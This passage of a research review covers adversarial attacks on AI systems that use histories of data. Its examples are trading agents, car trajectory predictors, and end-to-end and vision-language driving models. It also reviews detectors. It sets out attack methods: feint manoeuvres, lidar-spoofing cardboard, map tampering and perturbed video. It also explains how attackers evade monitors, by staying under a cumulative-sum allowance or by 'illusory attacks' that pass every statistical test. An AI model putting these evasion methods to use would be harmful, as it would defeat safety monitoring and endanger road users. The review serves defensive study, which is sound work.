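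Feedback also made a simulated crash worse without any attack on the trading agents. In the researchers' simulation of a crash about the size of the one in 2010, the price fell by 9.2%. When they added 400 agents that sold when prices fell, the drop increased to 17.3%.

Limit Up-Limit Down did not trigger in any of the 300 runs with a false headline. A pause that depends on a price staying at its limit may miss a fall that happens in one burst. Two controls outside the language model, an automatic freeze on orders and a fixed limit on losses, removed both effects.

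These results depend on how closely real agents would resemble one another, and the evidence is mixed. Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents copied others less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Other studies found that models copied analysts' ratings, even fake ones, and that agents given similar instructions traded alike. None of the reviewed studies measured such copying among agents in live markets.

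Regulators have become more concerned about AI in financial markets over the past year or so. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI, though he named herding as a possible risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was using simulations to study herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

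*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. His warning covers the main dangers in the research by Dou and by Wang and Saxena, but it does not describe a crash that such agents have already caused.

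## Manoeuvres and scenes arranged to mislead driving models

The fourth premise, that ordinary acts can serve as perturbations and set off feedback, applies to roads as well as markets. An autonomous car uses the past positions of nearby vehicles to forecast where they will go, so another driver can change the forecast by driving differently. Researchers have studied such perturbations much more than the feedback they can set off.

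### A drift that looks like a lane change

Suppose an autonomous car and another car are travelling side by side at 20 metres a second. Their lanes are 3.7 metres wide and each car is 1.7 metres wide, so the gap between them is 2 metres when both are centred in their lanes. The autonomous car records the other car's position twice a second and predicts that it will keep the sideways speed it had over the last half-second.

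The neighbour drifts half a metre towards the autonomous car, then starts to move back.

| Time | Sideways position | Sideways speed | Forecast position three seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.4 m | 0.6 m/s | 2.2 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.5 m | 0.2 m/s | 1.1 m |
| 2.0 s | 0.3 m | −0.4 m/s | −0.9 m |

After one second the neighbour has moved only 40 centimetres, but the forecast shows it crossing the whole 2-metre gap. The autonomous car may brake to let it in. To drop back 10 metres within three seconds, the autonomous car would have to brake at about 2.2 metres per second squared.

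Half a second later, the forecast no longer shows a collision. The driver can't keep up the false impression for long, because a car that continues sideways at 0.6 metres a second really will change lanes. If the autonomous car brakes for only that half-second, it slows by about 1.1 metres a second.

This trick works only on a model that uses past observations. A single image taken after one second would show a car slightly off-centre in its lane, which is no reason to brake. But a careful human driver might brake too, since a car that drifts like this is often changing lanes.

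### Searching for the most misleading path

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) looked for the paths that would most mislead a neural network. Their method shifts the past positions in a real car's recorded path, measures the error in the resulting forecast, and adjusts the shifts to increase that error.

Two limits keep the path plausible. No position may move by more than a metre, so a car that started in the middle of its lane stays in that lane. The car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration must also stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset. If a path breaks either limit, the method shrinks the whole perturbation until the path meets both.

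The researchers attacked three prediction models on 100 scenes from each of three datasets. Apolloscape and nuScenes cover city traffic, and NGSIM covers highways. The table gives the average distance in metres between the forecast and the car's recorded future path, before and after the attack.

| Model | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
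| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with a map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

Across all ten combinations, the white-box attack raised this error by an average of 167%, and the error at the last forecast position by 150%. In 62% of attacks, the forecast moved by more than half a lane's width, which the researchers consider enough to change what an autonomous car does.

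Trajectron++ was the most accurate model on normal highway data and the least accurate under attack. FQA was less affected, apparently because it relies mainly on the last two positions, so changing earlier ones had little effect. This somewhat supports the first premise, that a longer history gives an attacker more to alter, although the models also differ in many other ways.

The attacker did not need to know much about the model. A black-box attack worked nearly as well as a white-box one, since the attacker had only a few positions to choose. Paths designed for one model also raised another model's error in 90% of cases, though the effect was much weaker against Trajectron++.

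On the Apolloscape dataset, 54% of attacks on a single forecast moved it by more than half a lane. The share fell to 22% when the attacker had to mislead every forecast made during a three-second period, because the forecasts' input windows overlap.

In one case study, the other car drove beside the autonomous car and stayed within half a metre of its own original path. The forecast's average error towards the autonomous car's lane rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, so the other car seemed to be cutting in. Under the published planning rules of Baidu's Apollo software, the autonomous car would have tried to brake at 12 metres per second squared. Most cars cannot brake that hard, but even trying to could cause a rear-end collision. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the attack on Apollo in a driving simulator.

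### Could a real car follow these paths?

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argued in *AdvDO* that limits based on a dataset's statistics are too loose. Recorded accelerations in nuScenes exceed 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can reach. Positions are also recorded half a second apart, which makes it hard to tell how sharply a car turned between them.

Their own method works with the car's controls:

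1. It fills in the gaps in the recorded path, using a simple vehicle model in which acceleration and steering determine each new position.
2. It changes the acceleration and steering, within the limits of a real vehicle, and lets the model work out the new path.
3. It penalises paths that stray far from the original or run into other cars.

They compared it with the 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues on 150 nuScenes scenes. The table gives the average forecast error in metres for two models that also use a map.

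| Attack | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Earlier attack | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| Earlier attack with realistic limits | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| AdvDO | 3.39 | 3.20 |

Restricting the earlier attack to realistic paths removed nearly all of its effect, but a better search found drivable paths that distorted forecasts more than the unrealistic ones. An attacker's path can also distort the forecast for a third car, because these models are built on the assumption that road users react to one another. But Cao and colleagues found this effect much weaker.

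Some of the added error may come from the test itself, which compares the forecast with the original car's recorded future. If the attack leaves the car with a different speed and direction, the car may no longer be heading for that future, and the forecast could correctly predict where it would go. When the attack had to end with the car's original position and motion, the errors fell to 2.23 and 2.48 metres.

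*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) joins a car's false past path to its real future path. The method first finds a misleading past path, ignoring whether a car could drive it. It then simulates a car that steers towards a point further along that path, choosing a more distant point at higher speeds. A limit on how quickly the car can change its steering angle keeps the simulated path smooth, and this path ends at the first recorded future position.

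The attack raised the average error by 120% and the final error by 82%. None of its paths needed an acceleration above 1.8 metres per second squared, which is typical of gentle driving. About 10% of the paths from the 2022 method needed more than 6, roughly the limit for an ordinary car.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) worked out the attacker's future path as well as the past one. They used 1,024 left turns that 16 people made in a driving simulator while an autonomous car approached from the opposite direction. Trajectron++ read 1.2 seconds of each turn and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. The table shows attacks designed to maximise the average error.

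| What the attacker changed | Average error | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions, without physical limits | 4.05 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Positions, with the 2022 limits | 3.07 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering, with the future path kept close to the original | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

An average acceleration of 50 metres per second squared is about five times that of gravity, so no car could follow the paths that caused the largest errors. The most realistic attack still doubled the normal error, but only to 25 centimetres. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2022 method, because the recordings included collisions with extreme accelerations, which loosened the method's limits. Yin and colleagues found that, on other data, most of the method's paths stayed within an ordinary car's abilities.

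### Wrong forecasts and collisions

A forecast can be badly wrong without putting anyone in danger. In the left-turn test, 1.5% of normal forecasts showed the turning car hitting the autonomous one. The attack that added 4 metres of error cut this share to 0.7%, because the false paths tended to point away from the autonomous car. Even attacks designed to create false collisions raised the share to only about 2%.

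Schumann and colleagues also tried the reverse, hiding a real collision. The attacker's planned path hit the autonomous car in about 72% of cases, while the model's forecasts showed a collision only about 2% of the time. The attack had moved the attacker's past positions by no more than 5 to 7 centimetres on average, and the forecasts were about as accurate as usual for the original turn. The attacker succeeded mostly by driving differently in the next 1.2 seconds. Any forecaster would struggle with a driver who behaves normally and then turns into the autonomous car's path, and a driver willing to crash could do that without a carefully computed history.

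Cao and colleagues tested how two planners would respond to the false forecasts in the 150 nuScenes scenes. One followed fixed rules that kept it in its lane. The other used model predictive control, which plans ahead and replans at each step. In an open-loop test, the car follows one six-second plan to the end, while in a closed-loop test it makes a new plan every half-second.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop |
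|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 26 collisions | 12 collisions |
| Model predictive control | 10 collisions, 43 drives off the road | 7 collisions, 23 drives off the road |

Replanning roughly halved most of these figures, although the attacker also had a harder task in the closed loop, where it had to mislead six forecasts in a row. The other cars repeated their recorded movements whatever the autonomous car did, so a following car that would have braked in real traffic could hit the autonomous car from behind. The main results don't include a collision count for the same scenes without an attack, so it isn't clear how many of these collisions the attack caused.

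Feedback seems to work differently here than in the trend-following example, where each reaction pushed the price further. An autonomous car that brakes for a false lane change soon detects that the neighbouring car has stayed in its lane, and it can speed up again. Braking also moves it away from the position the attacker planned for. The more likely danger is that a driver behind doesn't react in time.

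### A parked car that seems to move

An attacker can also create false movement without driving. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed pieces of cardboard around a parked car. Extra lidar reflections from the cardboard shifted a passing autonomous car's estimate of the parked car's position.

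A small error in the position of a parked car would usually be harmless by itself. But the lidar's view of the stationary cardboard changes as the autonomous car approaches, and the error changes with it. As in tracker hijacking, the position error then produces a false velocity. If the estimate moves half a metre in half a second, the parked car appears to be pulling out at a metre a second.

The researchers tested this by recording sensor data from a real car at 5 to 10 km/h and running the driving software on the recordings afterwards, so the car did not brake by itself. In 18 of 20 passes, the attack shifted the planned path by more than a metre, often because the software planned to brake suddenly. Cardboard in random places never shifted the path that far in five passes on each side of the road.

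The attack also depended on knowing the victim's software and on lidar data that the attacker had collected by driving past the parked car beforehand. When the researchers moved the cardboard 30 centimetres from the computed positions, the attack succeeded on only one pass in five.

The 2024 attack focused on the forecast at one point on the road. In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to make the effect last by placing the objects where they would distort five successive frames. They simulated the objects in 50 recorded scenes from nuScenes.

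| Attack | False collision, familiar model | False collision, unfamiliar model |
|---|---|---|
| Random search for places | 27% | 14% |
| 2024 attack | 42% | 28% |
| 2025 attack | 64% | 26% |

A "false collision" means that the parked car's forecast path overlapped the autonomous car's planned path, not that the cars crashed. A planner that braked in response might avoid any contact. Over four successive forecasts, the 2025 attack averaged 53% success and the older one 26%, so its effect lasted longer. It also worked better than the older attack when the autonomous car passed up to a metre from the expected position. But its success on the model the attacker had prepared for ranged from 44% to 68% with different search settings, which suggests a lot of chance variation in only 50 scenes. On a model the attacker had not prepared for, it had no clear advantage.

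### Changing the map

Many prediction models also take a map as input, since a car is more likely to follow its lane than to drive onto the pavement. A map can limit the error caused by a false history. In the 2022 tests on nuScenes, Trajectron++'s error under attack was 6.81 metres with a map and 8.73 metres without one.

An attacker can also alter the map that a forecasting model uses. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can break into the server from which cars download their maps. Small changes to the map raised the forecast errors of four models by 29% to 110%, depending on the model and the measure. In one example, a model correctly forecast a car's left turn with the original map, but forecast a turn in the wrong direction with the altered map.

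Black-box attacks were weaker, and simple defences helped. For models that store the map as an image, filtering out very small details cut the increase in error to less than 5%. For models that store it as points along each lane, smoothing the lanes reduced the attack's effect by about 25%.

This attack doesn't involve an ordinary act. It also doesn't depend on past movements, so a model that forecast movement from one position and a map could have the same weakness. The attack is still a problem for a defender who checks only how other cars have moved, because those movements are all genuine.

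### One network from video to driving

An end-to-end driving model takes camera images and produces a planned path or driving commands, and it may not make a separate forecast for each neighbouring car. Without those forecasts, engineers have fewer intermediate results to check. For example, they can't check whether a car's forecast speed is physically possible, though they can still check the final plan, as Waymo does.

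An attacker has to influence an end-to-end driving model through its camera images. A misleading manoeuvre might still work because it would appear in the video, but the path studies described here all attacked separate prediction models. Most attacks on end-to-end models change the pixels directly, which requires either a printed pattern in the scene or access to the camera feed.

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked end-to-end driving models, including vision-language-action models, which use images and language to produce driving actions. Their method uses an image generator to make a slightly altered copy of each camera image. It chooses the changes that most distort the information about the road that the model's transformer extracts from the image. The attacker needs access to the transformer's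 internal calculations but not to the part of the model that plans the drive.

The researchers report that the attack substantially worsened driving on recorded data and in CARLA, a driving simulator, and also worked on models they had not designed it for. Because the attack alters each image separately, the results show that the newer systems are vulnerable to altered images but provide little evidence that their use of history is to blame.

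Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, targeted the links between video frames. They tested three models that describe driving videos in words: Dolphins, which was specially trained on driving, and two general-purpose models.

The attack has two stages. The first adds noise to important objects in selected frames, so that the frames no longer match their descriptions. The second adds noise where objects are moving and makes consecutive frames look less alike to the model, instead of keeping the noise consistent from frame to frame. The attack is black-box because the noise was designed on other models.

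They counted an attack as successful if the new description shared less than half its words with the original.

| Model | BDD100K, first stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, first stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

The second stage greatly increased the success rate on the general-purpose models. Bin Jahlan and colleagues conclude that attacking the links between frames is more effective than attacking single frames. But the second stage also added more noise, which may account for some of the improvement. On the 800 driving videos used from BDD100K, the similarity between the original and altered frames fell from 0.93 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. For the driving model, the second stage made no real difference on one dataset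 and added about 10 percentage points on the other.

The measure of success is also a weak guide to how the attacks would affect driving. A model's wording can vary for the same scene, and the study doesn't report how often the descriptions would have changed without an attack. Some changes did affect the meaning, though. In one video, Dolphins first described a car that moved forward and then stopped, but its description after the attack left out the stop. None of the three models was steering a car in these tests.

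### From recorded data to real roads

Most of these results come from recordings.

| Study | What the attacker changed | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Path of a nearby car | Recorded data, with a case in a driving simulator |
| Cao and colleagues | Path of a nearby car | Recorded data and simulated planning |
| Yin and colleagues | Path of a nearby car | Recorded data |
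| Schumann and colleagues | Path of an oncoming car | Recordings from a driving simulator |
| Lou and colleagues | Objects around a parked car | Recorded data and a real car, with planning computed afterwards |
| Yu and colleagues | Objects around a parked car | Recorded data |
| Zheng and colleagues | Map | Recorded data |
| Zeng and colleagues | Camera images | Recorded data and a driving simulator |
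| Bin Jahlan and colleagues | Video | Recorded data |

All nine papers describe experiments by researchers, not incidents in ordinary traffic. Only Lou and colleagues arranged a physical scene, and no real car drove the misleading path in any of the four studies of such paths.

According to both studies of placed objects, computed paths are too hard to follow exactly. The 2022 results lend this some support. When the attacker could move each position by at most 20 centimetres, 27% of attacks on Apolloscape still shifted the forecast by more than half a lane. If a change that small can create a false forecast, a steering error of the same size might undo it. A computer-controlled car could follow the path more closely than a person, but the attacker would still have to predict where the surrounding traffic would be.

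A simple feint needs less precision. In the first example, any drift of about 0.6 metres a second would have produced the false lane change, and a human driver could manage that without computing anything. This is probably the most practical attack of this kind but the least powerful, since it may cause only brief, light braking.

A planner with a safety margin is better protected against a car that really does cut in, but it also reacts more readily to a false alarm. If the autonomous car in the first example required a gap of at least a metre, it would brake in response to two of the forecasts instead of one. A planner with no margin could ignore the drift entirely by waiting for a second forecast to confirm the first, but it would then react half a second later to a real lane change.

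## Detecting manipulated sequences

A planner that waits for a second forecast before braking is using a simple detector, because it acts on a lane change only if the evidence lasts. According to the fifth premise, detectors work poorly on histories because manipulation looks much like natural change. How poorly they work depends on how many false alarms the defender can tolerate and whether the attacker knows about the detector.

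### How false alarms add up

If a Kalman filter's assumptions hold, the usual chi-squared test rejects about 5% of genuine measurements. With a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, each tracked object produces

30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms a second

An alarm causes little disruption if the filter merely ignores one measurement, but much more if the car makes an emergency stop or a trading firm shuts down its program. For a car to have only one false alarm in 100 hours of driving, the test could wrongly reject only about one measurement in 10.8 million. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the threshold would have to rise from 3.841 to about 28.5. In the earlier GPS example, the test would then accept readings up to 21 metres from the prediction instead of 7.8, so an attacker could shift readings much further without being detected.

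The defender could instead wait for several rejections in a row before raising an alarm. If errors in successive frames were independent, three false rejections in a row would occur only once every four or five minutes. But glare or heavy rain can spoil many frames together, so false alarms tend to cluster. Waiting also gives the attacker time, and in tests by Jia and colleagues, altering three frames was enough to hijack a tracker almost every time.

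### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines evidence more efficiently. It adds up the amounts by which the residuals exceed a fixed allowance:

new total = max(0, old total + size of residual − allowance)

The test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Most ordinary residuals are smaller than the allowance and pull the total back towards zero. A run of residuals slightly above the allowance pushes it up, even if none of them would stand out alone.

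Suppose the allowance is 1 metre and the threshold is 3 metres. The table shows three streams of readings. The first contains one wild reading. In the second, an attacker keeps every reading 1.8 metres ahead of the prediction, and in the third, only 0.9 metres ahead.

| Reading | Residual, one wild reading | Total | Residual, bold attacker | Total | Residual, careful attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
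| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 (alarm) | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | – | – | 0.9 | 0 |

A test that rejected only single readings more than 3 metres from the prediction would have flagged none of the three streams. The cumulative test does not flag the wild reading and detects the bold attacker at the fourth step, but it never detects the careful attacker, however long the attack lasts.

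### What the careful attacker can still do

An attacker who stays under the allowance can do only limited harm with each reading. If the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each reading, a residual of 0.9 metres shifts the estimate by 0.18 metres. Without another source of information to correct the filter, these shifts add up to 0.9 metres after five readings and 9 metres after fifty, so the test slows the attack but does not stop it.

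A second, accurate sensor limits the error. If a true reading follows each false one and the filter weights both equally, each true reading removes a fifth of the accumulated error. The error levels off and never exceeds 0.9 metres, because at that point each true reading removes as much error as each false one adds.

Whether 0.9 metres is safe depends on the road. In the GPS spoofing study by Shen, Won and colleagues, a shift of about that size would have sent a car off a local road. The defender could reduce the allowance to 0.4 metres, but if ordinary residuals average half a metre, the total would climb steadily even without an attack. A less noisy sensor therefore improves security as well as accuracy, because it lets the defender choose a smaller allowance.

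*Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) used a similar test to show that a small perturbation can still be detectable. The test compares how well the forecasting model and an alternative model predicted each new value, and it accumulates evidence against the forecasting model much as a cumulative sum does.

In one of Naveiro's examples, a supermarket uses 70 days of sales to decide how much of a product to stock for the weekend. With genuine data it should order 136 units. An insider who knows the model, the detection test and all the data can falsify the last three weeks of sales, and wants to cut the order to 116. When Naveiro computed the smallest set of changes that would do this, the test raised an alarm. When he designed the changes to avoid the test, they lowered the recorded weekend sales gradually over three weekends, and the test raised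 no alarm because the model had time to adapt. The test forced the attacker to act slowly, but the supermarket still ordered the wrong amount, so limiting the speed of manipulation gives little protection to someone who makes one large decision at the end.

### Sequences that pass every statistical test

Naveiro's attacker evaded one particular test. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) asked what an attacker would have to do to evade every test. They studied agents that observe a simulated world, act, and observe the result, with an attacker that replaced those observations with false ones.

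An attack is statistically undetectable if every possible sequence of observations and actions is equally likely with or without the attack. No test of the sequence can then do better than guessing, however much data it uses. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the difference between the two sets of probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when they are identical. They call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack. They also allow attacks with a small positive divergence, which a defender could detect with enough data.

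In a simple example, a system starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time. The agent observes the state and picks an action, earning an average reward of 1 if nobody interferes. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the reward to 0, but the agent then sees A two-thirds of the time, so a defender who counts the reports will notice the change.

To stay undetectable, the attacker has to report A and B in the same proportions as they occur. It can always report B when the state is A, but it can report A only half the time when the state is B, so that the agent still sees A a third of the time. This constraint raises the agent's average reward from 0 to 1/6.

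To escape detection, longer sequences must also change plausibly from one step to the next. A perfect illusory attack can show the agent a mirror image of its true starting position, then simulate how each action would change that false scene. If an agent were balancing a pole that leans left, it would see the pole leaning right and push the wrong way. The real pole would fall while the agent saw the simulated one recover.

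In practice, Franzmeyer and colleagues mostly trained attackers to stay close to the normal probabilities. They gave the agents a detector trained on normal sequences. It used a cumulative-sum rule and was set to raise a false alarm in 3% of runs. The table compares their attack with a standard attack of the same maximum size.

| Task | Normal reward | Reward under standard attack | Runs flagged | Reward under illusory attack | Runs flagged |
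|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| Keeping a pendulum upright | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| Hopping robot | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | −261 | 1.6% |
| Running robot | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |

The detector flagged the illusory attacks about as often as runs with no attack, or less often. Those attacks still did at least two-thirds as much damage as the standard ones. Ten students who watched short videos of the first two tasks called about 81% of the standard attacks suspicious, but only 32% of the illusory ones and 34% of the unaltered videos.

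This is the best support for the fifth premise, since it shows that a false history can be statistically normal and still do serious harm. But the attacker needs a great deal of control. This one had trained for four million steps, had an accurate model of the simulated world, and could alter everything the agent observed. An attacker creating such an illusion for a car would have to falsify the cameras, lidar, GPS and speed sensors consistently. One genuine sensor could expose the illusion, so Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend better protection for sensors as well as better detectors.

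### Comparing what happened with what should have happened

Defenders can use temporal consistency checks to detect manipulated sequences. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version. A separate network predicts the current video frame from earlier frames and the agent's own actions. The agent then compares how it would act on the real frame with how it would act on the predicted one.

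For example, the agent might move up with probability 0.9 on the real frame but only 0.2 on the predicted frame. A difference this large suggests that someone has altered the real frame. The agent can then act on the predicted frame instead, which lets it keep playing after the defence warns it of a possible attack.

Lin and colleagues tested this method on five Atari games, with half of all steps under attack. It generally detected attacks better than three methods that examined one frame at a time, which is direct evidence that a history of frames can help the defender. They plotted the balance between missed attacks and false alarms without choosing one setting, so they gave no single detection rate. Accuracy also depended on how well the network predicted the next frame, and a street is much less predictable than an Atari game.

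Lin and colleagues tested their defence against attackers who didn't know about it. They argued that an attacker who did know would have to start earlier, because the defence bases its prediction on earlier frames, which the attacker can't go back and change. That attacker would have to alter more frames than the attack itself needs, which would make the attack easier to notice.

### Whether a person moves like a car

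*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which detects attacks that change an object's label, such as a screen on the back of a car that makes a camera system classify the car as a pedestrian. PercepGuard uses only the sequence of boxes that the tracker draws around the object, not the image itself. A recurrent network classifies the object from the boxes' shape and movement, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the result differs from the camera system's label. It needs about five frames, or a sixth of a second.

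On recorded driving video, PercepGuard detected more than 99% of attacks by people who didn't know about it. When attackers had full knowledge of PercepGuard and also tried to make the bounding boxes look like a pedestrian's, detection fell to 86% against the largest patches.

The bounding boxes were not enough because they show only motion relative to the camera. If one car follows another at 30 miles an hour, the car in front hardly moves in the camera's view, and neither does a pedestrian seen from a stationary car. Man and colleagues therefore also checked the car's own speed and the object's relative speed, which can rule out a pedestrian keeping pace with a car at 30 miles an hour. In a simulator, detection of informed attackers rose to 99%, but it fell to 85% if they also controlled the speed sensor and to 73% if they controlled the lidar as well.

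In tests with real screens and projectors, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Its false-alarm rate was 5% on recorded video and 8% in the simulator. These rates are per object, not per frame, so they are less serious than the chi-squared figure. Even so, at the 5% rate, a car that passed 20 objects a minute would average about one false alarm a minute.

Later tests were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 altered sequences and measured an F1 score of 0.781 out of 1, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. Lou and colleagues made a parked car seem to move by placing cardboard around it. When they tested PercepGuard against a simulated version of this attack, it flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The attack shifts the boxes slightly and leaves the label alone, so the parked car still appears to move like a car. PercepGuard wasn't designed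 to detect this kind of attack, but the result shows how narrow a consistency check can be.

*VOGUES* (2024) looks for attacks on the tracker by reconstructing the parts of each object and checking that they behave consistently over time. It detected an average of 96.78% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3.29%. Attackers who knew about it needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier tracker attacks.

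### Landmarks and lane markings

Other checks compare a car's estimated movement with what its camera shows. If a GPS spoofer makes the estimate show the car sliding sideways, but the buildings in the camera image don't shift the other way, one of the two sources must be wrong.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses this principle to detect several kinds of attack. The program picks out distinctive points in each frame, such as corners, predicts where they should appear in the next frame, and measures how far the real points are from the predicted ones. In a simulator, it detected every staged attack within a tenth of a second on an ordinary processor. In one test, a false sideways shift of 20 centimetres per frame raised the measured error to 132, above the alarm threshold of 40.

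Xu and colleagues measured the errors that these kinds of attack produced, then set the thresholds to catch every case. The perfect result is therefore partly a consequence of how they chose the thresholds. A shift of 20 centimetres per frame is also very fast, since it moves the car two metres in ten frames. A spoofer who moved the position by a tenth as much might produce an error below the threshold.

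Shen's second study of this slower kind of attack, *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023), compared the car's estimated position with the lane markings its camera sees. Simple driver-assistance systems already use these markings to keep a car in its lane. Highly automated cars usually don't use them for localization, because the markings show only where the car is within its lane, not where it is on the map. Position within the lane is enough for a defender, because the GPS attacker's goal is to push the car out of the lane.

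On recordings of real drives, the method detected every attack before the car touched a lane line and raised no false alarms. Another method, which predicts a vehicle's motion from its control commands and works well for drones, performed close to random guessing. Cars move faster and in more varied ways than drones, and an error of less than half a metre can matter.

The new method fails where a road has no markings, such as at a junction. But the spoofer can't choose where the filter will become vulnerable, and only 15 of 1,813 attacks succeeded on an unmarked stretch.

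Shen and colleagues also planned what the car should do after an alarm, which most studies leave out. The car stops in its lane, using both the lane markings and the normal position estimate but giving less weight to whichever is steering it more sharply to the side. The researchers confirmed this in a simulator and on a full-size experimental vehicle. They then tried an idealized attacker who knew everything about the defence and avoided detection by staying below its alarm threshold. That attacker could not push the car far enough to achieve the attack's goal, just as the careful attacker's error levelled off when a second sensor was available. They didn't consider simultaneous attacks on the GPS and the lane detection.

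If the car stops whenever the detector raises an alarm, an attacker who only wants to block a road could trigger the detector deliberately.

### A detector for end-to-end driving

PercepGuard needs bounding boxes and labels, which an end-to-end driving model may not produce. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector that works directly on camera images. They first measured the attacks in closed-loop tests, where each driving decision affects what the cameras see next.

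Two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, were tested on a 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator. One attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabilizer. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
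| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Blurring every eleventh frame, or about two frames a second at 20 frames a second, was enough to make Transfuser drive dangerously. The other two attacks, which added false objects or coloured stripes, had more erratic effects. Interfuser, for example, scored 100 with moderate stripes in every frame, higher than with no attack. These results come from a single route, so chance could explain all but the largest differences.

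Interfuser resisted the attacks better because its controller enforces safety limits. The same controller made it stop needlessly on the normal route until it timed out, so false alarms can cause failures even without an attack.

The AD² detector takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. One part of the network checks whether the views agree, and another checks whether each scene follows from the one before. Sahu and colleagues trained the detector on labelled examples of the three attacks, and it correctly classified all 4,450 test samples from a different route.

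This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the detector had trained on the same three attacks and a rival designed for image classification already scored 98.1%, which left little room for improvement. The detector raised no false alarms on the 1,780 normal test samples, but that is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that rate could still mean a false alarm every 30 seconds. Sahu and colleagues tested the detector only on recorded images from the simulator. They did not switch it on in the closed-loop tests, which showed that the attacks are dangerous, so it is unknown whether the detector would have prevented the crashes.

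### Did the attacker know?

Testing a detector against attackers who don't know about it measures how conspicuous existing attacks are, but gives little evidence of how well the detector would catch attacks designed to evade it.

| Study | What the detector compares | Attacks detected | False alarms | Result against informed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Responses to real and predicted frames | No single rate | No single rate | Not tested |
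| Man and colleagues | An object's movement and its label | Over 99% | 5% | 86% detected, or 99% with speed data |
| *VOGUES* | The parts of an object over time | 96.8% | 3.3% | Perturbations had to be 30 times stronger |
| Xu and colleagues | Landmarks and estimated movement | All staged attacks | – | Staged attacks did not try to evade it |
| Shen and colleagues | Lane markings and estimated position | 100% | 0% | Attackers could hide but not reach their goal |
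| Sahu and colleagues | Camera views and successive frames | 100% | 0% | Not tested |

The three detectors that faced informed attackers kept most of their effectiveness. This is probably because the attacker had to fool both the driving system and the detector, and changes that fool the driving system often don't fool the detector. This result counts against the fifth premise, at least for driving. However, the people who built the detectors also designed the informed attacks, and an independent attacker with more time might find a better one.

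### Why spoofing is harder to recognise

The driving detectors mostly look for data that misrepresent the world. A spoofer's order is real, so comparing data feeds reveals nothing.

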